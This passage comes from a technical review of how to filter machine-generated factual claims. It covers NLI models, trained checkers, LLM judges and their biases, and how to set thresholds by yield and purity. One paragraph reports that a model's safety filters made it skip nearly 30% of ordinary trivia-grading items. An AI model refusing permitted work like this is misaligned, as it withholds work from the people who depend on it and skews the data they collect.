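| Thai | no | 78.6% |
| Swahili | yes | 74.6% |
| Urdu | yes | 74.4% |

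The three held-out languages average 80.6%, slightly above the 79.3% average for the 11 non-English languages with labelled pairs. Labelled pairs may still help, since Bulgarian might have scored higher with them. But Swahili and Urdu had as many pairs as German and scored about eight points lower, so something else must matter more. The most likely explanation is that the encoder was trained on less text in those languages, or that the machine translations were worse. According to the card, accuracy is probably lower in the other languages that the encoder covers but the fine-tuning data doesn't. *Afri-XNLI+* (2026) translates the XNLI development and test sets into several more African languages, which gives developers more data for measuring this.

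XNLI may also overstate the model's accuracy, because its pairs resemble those in MultiNLI. On English data, the model's accuracy is 86% on MultiNLI but 76% on the FEVER pairs, which are closer to Chung and colleagues' Wikipedia claims. It is 54% on ANLI, a collection of pairs that earlier models misclassified.

Developers can also have a language model write NLI data directly in the target language. In *SynthLLM*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana did this for Farsi. They used a mediocre summariser to condense news passages, expecting its mistakes to produce hypotheses that the passages don't entail. GPT-4o-mini then labelled over 100,000 of the resulting pairs. They trained a small model, mT5-base, on a balanced half of this data and then on 750 human-made pairs, and it reached 61% accuracy. The same model trained only on the human-made pairs reached 38%, barely better than guessing.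 Most of the gain came from the first 10,000 synthetic pairs.

This is a large improvement, but the new model is still not a good filter. Panahi and colleagues also tried an existing NLI model based on DeBERTa as a labeller, and it agreed with 74% of the human labels in the benchmark's training set. GPT-4o-mini reached 75% on the test set without any training. For Farsi, which is also in Laurer's data, using an existing model directly would probably work better than training a new one this way. The recipe makes more sense for languages that existing NLI models handle badly, if a language model can label pairs in them.

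Developers should test the exact model file they intend to run. In AIDAM's test of 500 claims, an earlier model scored about 60% with its original weights but 31% after a faulty conversion.

### Long sources and single sentences

AIDAM fine-tuned its model from Laurer's, and its card lists about 279 million parameters and an input limit of 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words for the source and claim together. Chung and colleagues' single sentences fit easily, but a news article often doesn't. The sample code on Laurer's card cuts off anything beyond the limit without a warning. If the evidence is cut off, the model will probably label a supported claim neutral, and the filter will discard it.

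Long premises cause trouble even when they fit, because most NLI training data consists of single sentences. Laban and colleagues give an example with a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which the document doesn't support. When they entered the full document and summary, the model gave entailment a probability of 0.91. They then ran it on every pair of sentences and got these entailment probabilities:

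| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of their method, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support for that summary sentence, and averages these values. Here they are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. The low value in the third column also shows that the third summary sentence is the problem.

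The average does not follow the conjunctive rule, under which one unsupported part fails the text. A ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would average 0.89. A filter that applies the rule should take the lowest column value, which is 0.04 in both cases.

Taking the highest value in each column becomes riskier as the source gets longer, because every additional sentence is another chance for a wrong high score. If the model wrongly gave a high score to one unrelated pair in 100, and its errors were independent, an unsupported claim would pass 28% of the time when checked against 33 sentences, the average document length in one of the test sets. Laban and colleagues' second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses the whole distribution of scores in each column and learns from 10,000 artificial examples how to weigh it. It raised the average balanced accuracy on six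 datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%. On the later benchmark in *MiniCheck*, however, SummaC-Conv scored lower than SummaC-ZS, at 62.1% against 67.9%. The decision threshold may explain part of this, because Laban and colleagues tuned it for each dataset and *MiniCheck* used a fixed one.

Laban and colleagues also measured how much the size of the pieces matters. These are the balanced accuracies of SummaC-ZS with two NLI models, one trained on MNLI (another name for MultiNLI) and one trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset:

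| Source in | Summary in | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | One piece | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| One piece | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Sentences | One piece | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting both texts turns the first model from a nearly useless checker into a decent one. Laban and colleagues recommend splitting both texts generally, but their results for the second model give little support to that advice, since it did best when the source stayed whole and only the summary was split. Better training data seems to have solved most of the problem that splitting was meant to solve. Splitting only the source works poorly with the second model because a single source sentence can rarely support a whole summary.

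Splitting the source also removes context. Suppose a source reads "Berbice was a Dutch colony. It passed to Great Britain in 1814." The second sentence alone doesn't identify what passed to Great Britain, and the first doesn't mention Great Britain, so a strict model should label the claim "Berbice passed to Great Britain" neutral against each sentence. Claims that combine facts from several sentences have the same problem. Using pairs of sentences helps, but Laban and colleagues' pairs didn't overlap, so sentences 2 and 3 never appeared together. Overlapping pairs would fix this but would require nearly twice as many comparisons. That would further slow SummaC, which handled about 430 documents per minute in their tests, compared with about 6,200 for whole-document checking.

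Newer encoders may make splitting less necessary. The training data for Hugging Face's *ModernBERT base nli* includes document-level pairs, and the model card describes the model as very good at reasoning over long contexts.

### Additions and omissions

Entailment has a direction, so the source and the generated text can each serve as the premise. When the source is the premise and the text is the hypothesis, the model tests whether the source supports everything in the text, and a low score points to additions. Swapping them tests whether the text conveys everything in the source, and a low score then points to omissions.

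*Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning* (Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent, 2025) turns this test into a reference-free metric for generators that have to express every fact in a small graph. One graph gives the birth date, birthplace and university degree of the astronaut Alan Bean. The text "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas and was in the Apollo 12 mission" contains two facts, one of which is in the graph, so its precision is 1/2. It conveys one of the graph's three facts, so its recall is 1/3.

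Soto Martinez and colleagues started from Laurer's model and trained it to predict these fractions in place of the three labels. To get training data, they added, removed or altered facts in graphs with known correct texts and machine-translated the texts from English into five languages. This gave 1.77 million examples. They then compared the scores with human ratings of 50 texts in each of four languages:

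| Language | Correlation for precision | Correlation for recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Russian | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Welsh | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Maltese | 0.38 | 0.30 |

These correlations are respectable except in Maltese, but probably somewhat inflated. The team picked the texts so that the metric's scores were evenly spread. Correlations tend to be higher on such a sample than on ordinary output, where most texts may be similarly good.

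The additional training was essential in most languages. Without it, Laurer's model had negative or insignificant correlations with standard reference-based scores. Against human ratings from earlier contests, it matched the fine-tuned version in Russian but did poorly in the other languages. Lists of facts are very different from the sentences in NLI data, so the model may not be as weak on ordinary text.

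For short claims, only whether the source entails the claim tests quality, because a claim is supposed to leave out most of its source. Checking whether the claim entails the source can still be useful when the source is a single sentence. If each entails the other, the claim paraphrases the source, and developers may not want too many paraphrases.

### Shortcuts and translation errors

NLI models can reach the right label without comparing the two texts. Crowd workers who need a contradiction often write a negative sentence, and models learn the habit. In each of XNLI's 15 languages, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two words that best predict contradiction. Researchers call such clues annotation artefacts. Conneau and colleagues cite a classifier that read only one text of each pair and still got 53% right, when guessing would give about 33%. (They write that it read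 the premise, but they must mean the hypothesis, since that is where the clues are.)

This is a particular danger for claims that the source should refute. Chung and colleagues' claim that Tolkien's Elves "are not sundered" contains "not", so a model might label it a contradiction regardless of the source. The filter might also reject supported claims because they contain a negation. A simple test is to run the filter again with an unrelated source. If many claims keep the label "contradiction", the model is relying on their wording.

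Developers can similarly test whether a filter relies on shared words or misses differences in numbers. "Great Britain passed to Berbice under the treaty of 1814" uses almost the same words as the true claim, and "Berbice passed to Great Britain in 1841" only swaps two digits of the correct year. A filter that accepts either sentence is not comparing meanings closely enough.

A model can pass such tests and still be a poor filter, because generators make subtler mistakes. Laban and colleagues tested FactCC-CLS, a classifier trained on summaries with errors inserted by rule, such as added negations. Its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on the dataset that came with it, but only 57.6% and 59.4% on two other collections of real summaries, where guessing would give 50%.

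A label that was right in English may be wrong in translation. In one XNLI pair, "standing" entails "upright", but the Chinese version has "sitting upright", which turns the entailment into a contradiction. Conneau and colleagues had bilingual annotators relabel 100 pairs in English and 100 in French. The annotators recovered the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so professional translation seems to have introduced few labeling errors, although samples of 100 could easily miss a difference of several points. Laurer's model scores 87% on the English test set, close to the annotators' 85%, so XNLI may no longer distinguish well between good models in English.

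Machine translation is riskier. *Natural Language Inference (NLI) datasets in Czech*, a collection of three machine-translated datasets, warns that some labels may no longer be correct. Laurer excluded XNLI's own machine-translated training data because he considered the 2018 translations too poor. Even perfect translations would reproduce what English speakers wrote about and how they wrote it, so a high score on German XNLI is only indirect evidence that a model will work on sentences from the German Wikipedia.

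### Checkers trained for the task

Checking generated text often requires a model to combine several sentences of a source, but ordinary NLI data rarely does. In 2024, *MiniCheck* created training data to teach this skill. GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving out one of these sentences usually gave a second document that no longer supported the claim, and GPT-4 checked that the fact had lost its support. A second method started from human-written documents and deleted their sentences one at a time.

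This produced only 14,000 examples, to which the team added 21,000 difficult pairs from ANLI. The best model, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on ten English datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test items cost 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. The same base model trained on ANLI alone scored 61.4%, and an NLI model with 11 billion parameters and 1.7 million training examples scored 61.0%. The choice of training data mattered more than its quantity or the size of the model.

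General language models soon overtook *MiniCheck*, and specialised checkers have since caught up again. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with eight billion parameters that writes an explanation before its verdict. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for some of 52,000 existing examples, then filtered those, which reduced the whole training set to 28,000. An example passed only if DeepSeek's verdict matched the known label, the explanation made a smaller model more confident in that label, and the example helped that model with a varied set of other cases. The filter was not reference-free, because the first condition requires known labels. After training the model on these examples, the team trained it on further ones, rewarding correct verdicts and explanations that led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

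Si and colleagues compared the checkers on 12 datasets. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two labels. The costs are for 1,200 items.

| Checker | Average macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | not given |

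It would be fairer to call this result a tie with GPT-5.2 than a win, although Si and colleagues present it as a win. GPT-5.2 was ahead on seven of the datasets and FaithLens on four, and stronger general models have come out since. The difference in cost is much more impressive. MiniCheck's score here is not comparable with the earlier 74.7%, because this test used a larger version of MiniCheck, a different measure and cleaned test data. Filtering the training examples added about five points, since the same procedure without it scored 81.2.

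Neither checker can replace Laurer's older model for data like Chung and colleagues'. Both were trained on English data, and their developers report no tests in other languages. Both also output only two labels, so they can detect when a source supports a claim about Berbice but not when it refutes the claim.

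## Language models as judges of claims

The prompt sets the criterion an LLM judge applies, so a single model can check both whether a claim is supported and whether it has the other qualities of a good claim. How well it does this depends on what the prompt contains and on the required answer format.

### Parts of a judge prompt

A prompt for a support check could read as follows:

> Source: Berbice, a former Dutch colony, passed to Great Britain under the British-Dutch treaty of 1814.
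>
> Claim: The treaty of 1814 gave Berbice back to the Netherlands.
>
> Compare the claim with the source. Use only the source, even if you know more about the subject or think the source is wrong. The claim may round numbers.
>
> First copy the words from the source that determine the label. If any part of the claim fails, copy that part too. Then write one label on the last line: SUPPORTED if the source supports every part of the claim, CONTRADICTED if it rules out at least one part, UNDECIDED otherwise.

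The right label here is CONTRADICTED. The prompt omits the label the developers requested from the generator, because a judge that is told a claim was meant to be false may label it false for that reason. It is safer to have the judge label the claim without that information and have the program compare the two labels.

Some prompts let the judge use knowledge from outside the source. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses a prompt that has the judge check claims against "the provided context and general knowledge". A judge with these instructions could well accept the claim about the Cordillera Central.

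When a judge quotes the source to support its verdict, the program can search the source for the quotation and reject the verdict if the quotation is invented. Judges are less dependable at finding what is wrong with a claim than at noticing that something is wrong. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in chains of reasoning and tested three judges. The judges detected an error in 83% to 95% of cases, but even the best found its exact location only 68% of the time.

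The prompt has the language model give the evidence before the label because the model writes its answer in order, so a reason can only influence a label that comes after it. The benefit of reasoning varies. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge whether comments in peer reviews describe the reviewed paper correctly. For papers on language processing, GPT-5.5 did no better than guessing without reasoning first, and clearly better with a medium amount of reasoning. For machine learning papers, reasoning made almost no difference.

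A program also needs a rule for replies that contain no label. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to grade trivia answers, but the model's safety filters made it skip nearly 30% of them. Discarding everything that a judge refuses to label would probably leave less data on subjects like war and crime.

### Scores and labels

Many judges give a score from 1 to 5. The best-known version is *G-EVAL* by Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023). Its prompt describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence. The model writes a list of evaluation steps, which is added to the prompt, and then fills in a form with only the score. The generated steps need proofreading, because in the paper's own diagram one step gives the scale as 1 to 10 but the highest score as 5.

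Liu and colleagues noticed that one number often dominates the scores and that models give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. This is a problem for filters, because no threshold can separate claims that all score 5. Their solution is to use the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

If the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the scores 3, 4 and 5, the weighted score is 0.3 + 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.5. The table compares this claim with two other invented ones.

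| Claim | p(1) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5 | 4.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 5 | 4.88 |
| C | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 5 | 4.50 |

Whole-number scoring would rate all three claims 5. Weighting separates A from B, so a threshold of 4.7 would keep only B. But A and C still tie, even though the model assigns a one-in-eight probability to the lowest score for C. C is the more worrying claim for a support check, so it helps to check the probability of low scores as well as the average.

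GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for each score 20 times and counting the answers. Weighting scores by probability raised GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings of summaries only from 0.502 to 0.514, but raised the weaker GPT-3.5's from 0.346 to 0.401. For filters, the main benefit is a finer threshold. The *DKL* project, for example, kept only question-answer pairs rated 10 out of 10, and weighted scores would have let it rank those pairs. Song and colleagues used a simpler method, asking GPT-5.5 to state a probability as a whole number from 0 to 100.

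Category labels suit support checks better than scores. A support score of 2 out of 5 could mean that the source contradicts the claim or that it neither supports nor contradicts it, and fact-checking data needs to distinguish these cases. Labels can also have probabilities. If "supported" counts as 1 and the other labels as 0, the weighted score is the probability of "supported", which developers can use like the entailment probability of an NLI model.

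### Comparisons, checklists and atomic claims

Some judges choose the better of two texts. This is common for chatbot answers but less useful for filtering, since both claims may be bad. It makes more sense for choosing between claims from the same source that have already passed a support check.

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced direct scoring with checklists. People first divide a criterion into narrower ones and write yes/no questions for them, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. A language model adds more questions and removes those that overlap or are irrelevant. The judge then answers every question, and the score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

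Checklists help mainly by making scores depend less on which model is the judge. When 12 models rated summaries, Fleiss' kappa between them was 0.48 with checklists and 0.19 with G-Eval. Agreement with human ratings improved less consistently. GPT-4o's correlation with them rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

*AutoChecklist* (2026), a toolkit with ten ready-made checklist methods, argues that yes/no questions avoid the subjectivity of scales. This is only partly true, because "Is the claim informative?" is just as subjective with two possible answers as with five. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi (2025) found that checklist questions often match human-written criteria even when their answers correlate poorly with human scores. Furuhashi suspects that inconsistent human ratings explain the poor correlation,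 but people may also give those criteria little weight.

Averaging the answers is risky for a filter. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a chatbot had information about a concert so bad that four people sued the band, yet it replied that the concert "was really cool". The reply met seven of eight requirements for naturalness and scored 0.88. A claim that met seven of eight requirements but had no support from its source would get the same score. Developers should require a claim to pass every important question, as Wright and colleagues did with their four conditions for an acceptable claim.

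Judges can also check atomic claims one by one. *HalluScan* scores a text by the share of its claims that the judge considers supported. Song and colleagues stay closer to the conjunctive rule by giving a comment the score of its weakest part:

score of the comment = lowest score among its premises

A language model first rewrites the comment as one to six explicit premises without seeing the paper, and a cheaper model then checks each premise against the paper. The premises include assertions that the comment only implies. For example, the question "Did the authors test other models?" implies that the paper doesn't report such tests.

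Splitting summaries into claims seems to help weak judges more than strong ones. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared checking claims separately with judging whole summaries on four sets of summaries. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 67.8% balanced accuracy with separate claims and less than 59% with whole summaries. GPT-4o did worse with separate claims, at 73.0% against about 77%. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not be the only cause of these differences.

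### Known errors and how to measure them

Judges that compare two texts can favour one because of its position. To measure this, developers repeat each comparison with the order swapped and count how often the winner changes. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders about two thirds of the time. A filter that judges one claim at a time avoids this error. Order may still matter when a prompt lists several claims, so *HalluScan* shuffles them.

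To test for length bias, researchers pad a text without adding information and check whether the verdict changes. In the same 2023 study, Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version more than 90% of the time, whereas Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in the judges of 2026. A correlation between length and score is weaker evidence of bias. Song and colleagues found that longer review comments contain more errors, so a good judge should score them lower on average. They therefore compared comments of similar length.

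Leniency is a more serious problem for filters because it changes what they keep. *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of whether vision models reach correct answers through sound reasoning, ran two judges with the same prompt on the same items. Averaged over nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the reasoning behind 34% of correct answers, and GPT-5.6 failed 54%. The judges ranked the nine models similarly, so the difference hardly affects a leaderboard. But a filter with the same cutoff would keep 66% of the correct answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 46% with GPT-5.6.

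Developers need human labels or planted errors to tell which judge is right, because these rates don't show it. In *C2-Faith*, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the planted errors, the most of any judge, but it also flagged 29.6% of the chains that had none, compared with 10.4% for a rival judge. Jain and colleagues' judges of Python comments were too lenient and passed most of the invalid ones.

Developers can measure a judge's sensitivity to wording by rephrasing the prompt and rerunning the same items. Tamber and colleagues tried two established prompts for judging whole summaries. Qwen-2.5 72B averaged 67.4% with one and 75.3% with the other, while GPT-4o changed by less than a point. Changing the criterion can sharply alter even a strong model's judgments, as it did for GPT-5.4 when Valjakka and colleagues asked about factual correctness instead of faithfulness. Their two main prompts also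 differed in structure, so they wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the correctness prompt, which helps separate the effect of the criterion from that of the layout.

Verdicts can also change between runs, because models normally choose their words partly at random. If a judge labels a claim "supported" with a probability of 0.9, two runs will disagree about whether it is supported 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Lee and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. This makes verdicts more repeatable but does not make a doubtful verdict more certain. Providers also update their models, so developers should record the exact version, as Song and colleagues did. Another error, self-preference, depends on which model wrote the claims.

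### Reliability on support

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection they assembled from 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. On QAGS, a set of summaries labelled for factual consistency, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human labels, close to the 0.74 that individual human raters reached with the combined human judgment.

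On *FaithBench*, from the same year, judges barely beat guessing. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), who built *FaithBench*, had people label summaries by ten language models. These are some of the balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 56.3% |
| MiniCheck (best version tested) | Trained checker | 55.0% |
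| True-NLI | NLI model | 50.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 44.9% |

Much of the difference comes from how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries. They ran five checkers, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and kept the articles whose summaries the checkers disagreed on most. When two checkers disagree on a yes/no question, one must be wrong, so this selection pushes the accuracy of those five towards 50%. *FaithBench* therefore measures how judges perform on hard cases, and Bao and colleagues warn against applying its rankings to ordinary summaries.

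People also found these cases hard, and in the first round of labelling, before the annotators discussed their differences, agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Bao and colleagues added two labels for borderline cases: "questionable" for text that people might reasonably dispute, and "benign" for information that is not in the article but fits common knowledge or logic. Tamber and colleagues later left out both groups and pooled the annotators' labels differently. In their tests, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose to 62.5% with a prompt from the same earlier study, and the best judge, o3-mini, reached 68.8%.

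Showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article with human annotations raised o3-mini to 84.0%. This is a big improvement, but the method has little use in filtering newly generated data, because nobody has annotated nine claims from every source. Even with these examples, the judge flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. A filter that tests strictly for support should reject all 84.

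Newer models do better on standard tests, as GPT-5.2 did in Si and colleagues' comparison, but Song and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 are much weaker. They tested it on 9,267 review comments about 217 papers and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct comment above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. GPT-5.5 scored between 63% and 68% in the three fields they covered, so it ranked only about two pairs in three correctly. They write that a frontier model "checks comments well", which seems to overstate these results.

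This task is far harder than checking a claim against a Wikipedia sentence. The papers have a median length of 8,500 to 14,400 tokens, depending on the field, and review comments often combine several assertions or leave them implicit. When human annotators wrote out the premises, Jev, a cheap model that returns only the probability that a statement holds, was as accurate as GPT-5.5. Chung and colleagues' short, explicit claims should therefore suit both kinds of filter much better than review comments.

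### Reliability on claim quality

Judges are less consistent on the other qualities of a good claim, although the clearest figures come from older models. On a JUDGE-BENCH dataset of sentences that people had labelled as acceptable English or not, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.34, while Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, had the highest at 0.55. A judge that is good at checking support may therefore be poor at checking grammar.

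Agreement with human ratings can also vary within the same kind of text. JUDGE-BENCH includes two sets of summaries that people rated on four qualities each. GPT-4o's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.59 on one set, close to the human level of 0.62, but only 0.35 on the other. All the judges agreed poorly with people on how engaging a text is, which is probably the closest of the tested qualities to whether a claim is worth checking. Bavaresco and colleagues also found better agreement on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is what filters mostly handle.

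Part of the problem is that people also disagree about quality. When three annotators applied Lee and colleagues' checklist for the relevance of summaries, their kappa was 0.53. No judge can closely match human labels that another person couldn't. Judges are reasonable for removing claims with clear faults, such as a missing subject, but small differences in their informativeness scores probably mean little.

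### Agreement on short answers

Judges agree much more often on easier tasks, such as grading short answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Hu and colleagues gave this task to GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and all three agreed on 97.7% of the items. The judges accepted about two thirds of the answers, so two judges would agree about 57% of the time by chance. Their kappa was roughly 0.96, so the high agreement isn't just a result of most answers being correct.

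However, the prompts included the correct answers. The judges only had to decide whether two answers, such as "Washington" and "Washington, D.C.", mean the same thing, so the comparison does not test reference-free filtering. The sample was also small. It started with 200 questions and excluded every item that any judge skipped, and Gemini skipped nearly 30%.

The judges were probably right, though their agreement alone doesn't prove it. Five doctoral students graded 100 answers, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5-mini's on 99. The exception was an off-topic answer that contained the words "I don't know", which GPT-5-mini treated as a refusal and the students marked as wrong.

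A reference answer doesn't guarantee such agreement. Valjakka and colleagues' judges were also given reference answers, and some of their questions came from the same trivia dataset, yet every automatic method agreed with the human annotator much less than a second annotator did. Hu and colleagues had asked for short-phrase answers and told the judges to allow extra words, which made disagreements over additional true information less likely.

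### Cost, speed and what each filter misses

Judging millions of claims with a frontier model is expensive. At the prices in Si and colleagues' comparison, checking 3.8 million claims would cost about $48,000 with GPT-5.2 and about $320 with their own small checker. Chung and colleagues' sources are single sentences, so the actual cost would probably be lower. But costs are hard to predict, so a small trial batch is worth running first. Hu and colleagues put the cost of grading 200 short answers with Claude and Gemini at about $150, or 38 cents per verdict, which is surprisingly high for such short prompts.

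A cheaper judge may be enough. Lee and colleagues paid $66 to rate 1,600 summaries with GPT-4 Turbo, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. With GPT-4o-mini, the same job cost $1.30 and the correlation was 0.49. Both models are now old, but the comparison is easy to repeat with current ones.

NLI models and similar classifiers are fast mainly because they don't write text. Jev took about 4% as long as GPT-5.5 to check a comment on a language-processing paper and cost about 2% as much. Checkers that write out their reasoning lose most of this speed advantage. Those in *InFi-Check* (2026) cost a third to a sixth as much as closed commercial models, but they took 34 to 38 seconds to check a long item, while the commercial models took about 50.

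A judge can catch faults unrelated to support, such as a claim that doesn't name its subject or one too vague for any evidence to confirm or refute. It can also handle implied assertions well, at least if it reasons first. On the comments about language-processing papers, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 63, while Jev on its own scored 50.

The case for NLI models is strongest for claims that are true but not supported by the source, like the benign additions that o3-mini mostly let through. An NLI model has learned less about the world than a language-model judge, so it is more likely to flag a claim that the source doesn't mention. It also always returns a score, which is the same each time it runs on the same input.

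NLI models can be wrong even when their confidence is high. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) measured one model's accuracy on claims where its confidence exceeded 99%. The model was right on 98.5% of those from FEVER, whose claims are based on Wikipedia, but on only 90.1% of those from a set of scientific claims.

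## From scores to decisions: thresholds and combined filters

The quality of filtered data depends on both the filter's error rates and the share of candidates that were good to begin with. Developers therefore also need to know the yield, which is the share of candidates that the filter keeps, and the purity, which is the share of kept items that are good.

### Yield and purity

Let p be the share of good candidates, s the probability that the filter passes a good one, and f the probability that it passes a bad one. Then

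yield = ps + (1 − p)f

purity = ps / yield

Suppose 70% of the generated claims are good, and an LLM judge passes 90% of the good claims and 30% of the bad ones. The yield is 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 and the purity is 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875. The judge reduces the share of bad claims from 30% to 12.5% and discards a tenth of the good ones.

Purity is easier to understand as odds, the ratio of good claims to bad ones. A filter multiplies these odds by s/f, which is 3 for this judge, so odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 1. A stricter judge that passed 45% of good claims and 15% of bad ones would reach the same purity with half the yield.

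The starting odds matter just as much. The same judge would give a purity of 0.96 if 90% of the generator's claims were good, but only 0.75 if 50% were. A purity measured on one generator's output, or in one language, therefore doesn't apply to another, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Setting a threshold from a labelled sample

Raising the threshold on a score lowers both s and f. To see by how much, developers can have people label a random sample of scored candidates, then count how many good and bad ones each threshold would keep. The table shows these counts for an invented sample of 200 claims, 140 of them good, with scores from 1 to 10.

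| Keep scores of | Good kept | Bad kept | Yield | Purity | Upper bound on bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 19% |
| 9 or more | 112 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 19% |
| 8 or more | 130 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 24% |
| 7 or more | 136 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 30% |

The last column allows for luck in the sample. It uses a formula from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026):

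upper bound = observed bad share + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of sampled items that the threshold keeps, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, set to 5%. The procedure considers only thresholds that keep at least 20 sampled items. It starts at the strictest of these and moves down until the bound is no longer below a chosen limit, then selects the last threshold that passed. With a limit of 20% bad claims, it would choose a threshold of 9.

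This guaranteed limit is much higher than the observed bad share of 7%. The formula is cautious, and an exact binomial calculation would give a bound of about 12% for the same threshold. To guarantee less than 10% with the formula, developers would need at least 185 kept items in the sample, even if none of them were bad. The guarantee also assumes that the sample resembles the data to be filtered, so developers need new labels for a new generator or language.

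*Filtering with Confidence* (2025) offers a different guarantee, which applies to the set of texts generated from each source. For every source in a labelled sample, it finds the lowest threshold at which the bad texts that pass stay within a set limit. It then chooses a threshold high enough for most of those sources. With 99 labelled sources and a target of 90%, for example, the standard method takes the 90th lowest threshold.

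Many projects pick a strict threshold, like the 10 out of 10 that *DKL* required of its question-answer pairs. That score is the sum of up to 3 points for accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clarity and 3 for usefulness, so a pair must get full marks on all four. The threshold works like a conjunctive rule, so a good average can't hide one serious fault. But the prompt includes only the question and answer, not the book they came from, so the filter can catch a vague question more reliably than an unsupported answer.

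The filter removed 17 of the 24 ill-formed pairs (71%) that human experts found in a sample of 100. With so few ill-formed pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 87%. The yield formula gives an estimate of how many good pairs the filter lost. The filter kept 74% of one book's pairs and 68% of the other's, an average of 71%. The experts' sample drew equally on both books and gives p = 0.76 and f = 7/24 = 0.29. Solving for s:

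s = (0.71 − 0.24 × 0.29) / 0.76 ≈ 0.84

The filter therefore probably discarded about one good pair in six and raised purity from 0.76 to about 0.90. That is a reasonable trade for a test set, but a threshold of 9 might have been better. The pairs already labelled would have been enough to check this.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose developers run an NLI model on the claims that the LLM judge has passed. On its own, the NLI model passes 85% of good claims and 25% of bad ones. If its errors are independent of the judge's, it multiplies the odds that a passed claim is good by 0.85/0.25 = 3.4, from 7 to 23.8, and purity rises to 0.96.

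In the worst case, however, every bad claim that the NLI model passes is one that the judge also passed. If the two still err independently on good claims, the results are:

| Filters | Good kept | Bad kept | Yield | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0.630 | 0.090 | 0.720 | 0.875 |
| NLI model only | 0.595 | 0.075 | 0.670 | 0.888 |
| Both, independent errors | 0.536 | 0.023 | 0.558 | 0.960 |
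| Both, shared errors on bad claims | 0.536 | 0.075 | 0.611 | 0.877 |

When the two filters share errors, adding the NLI model removes 15% of the good claims that the judge had kept and raises purity by only 0.002. The combination is worse than the NLI model alone, because the NLI model alone keeps the same bad claims and more of the good ones.

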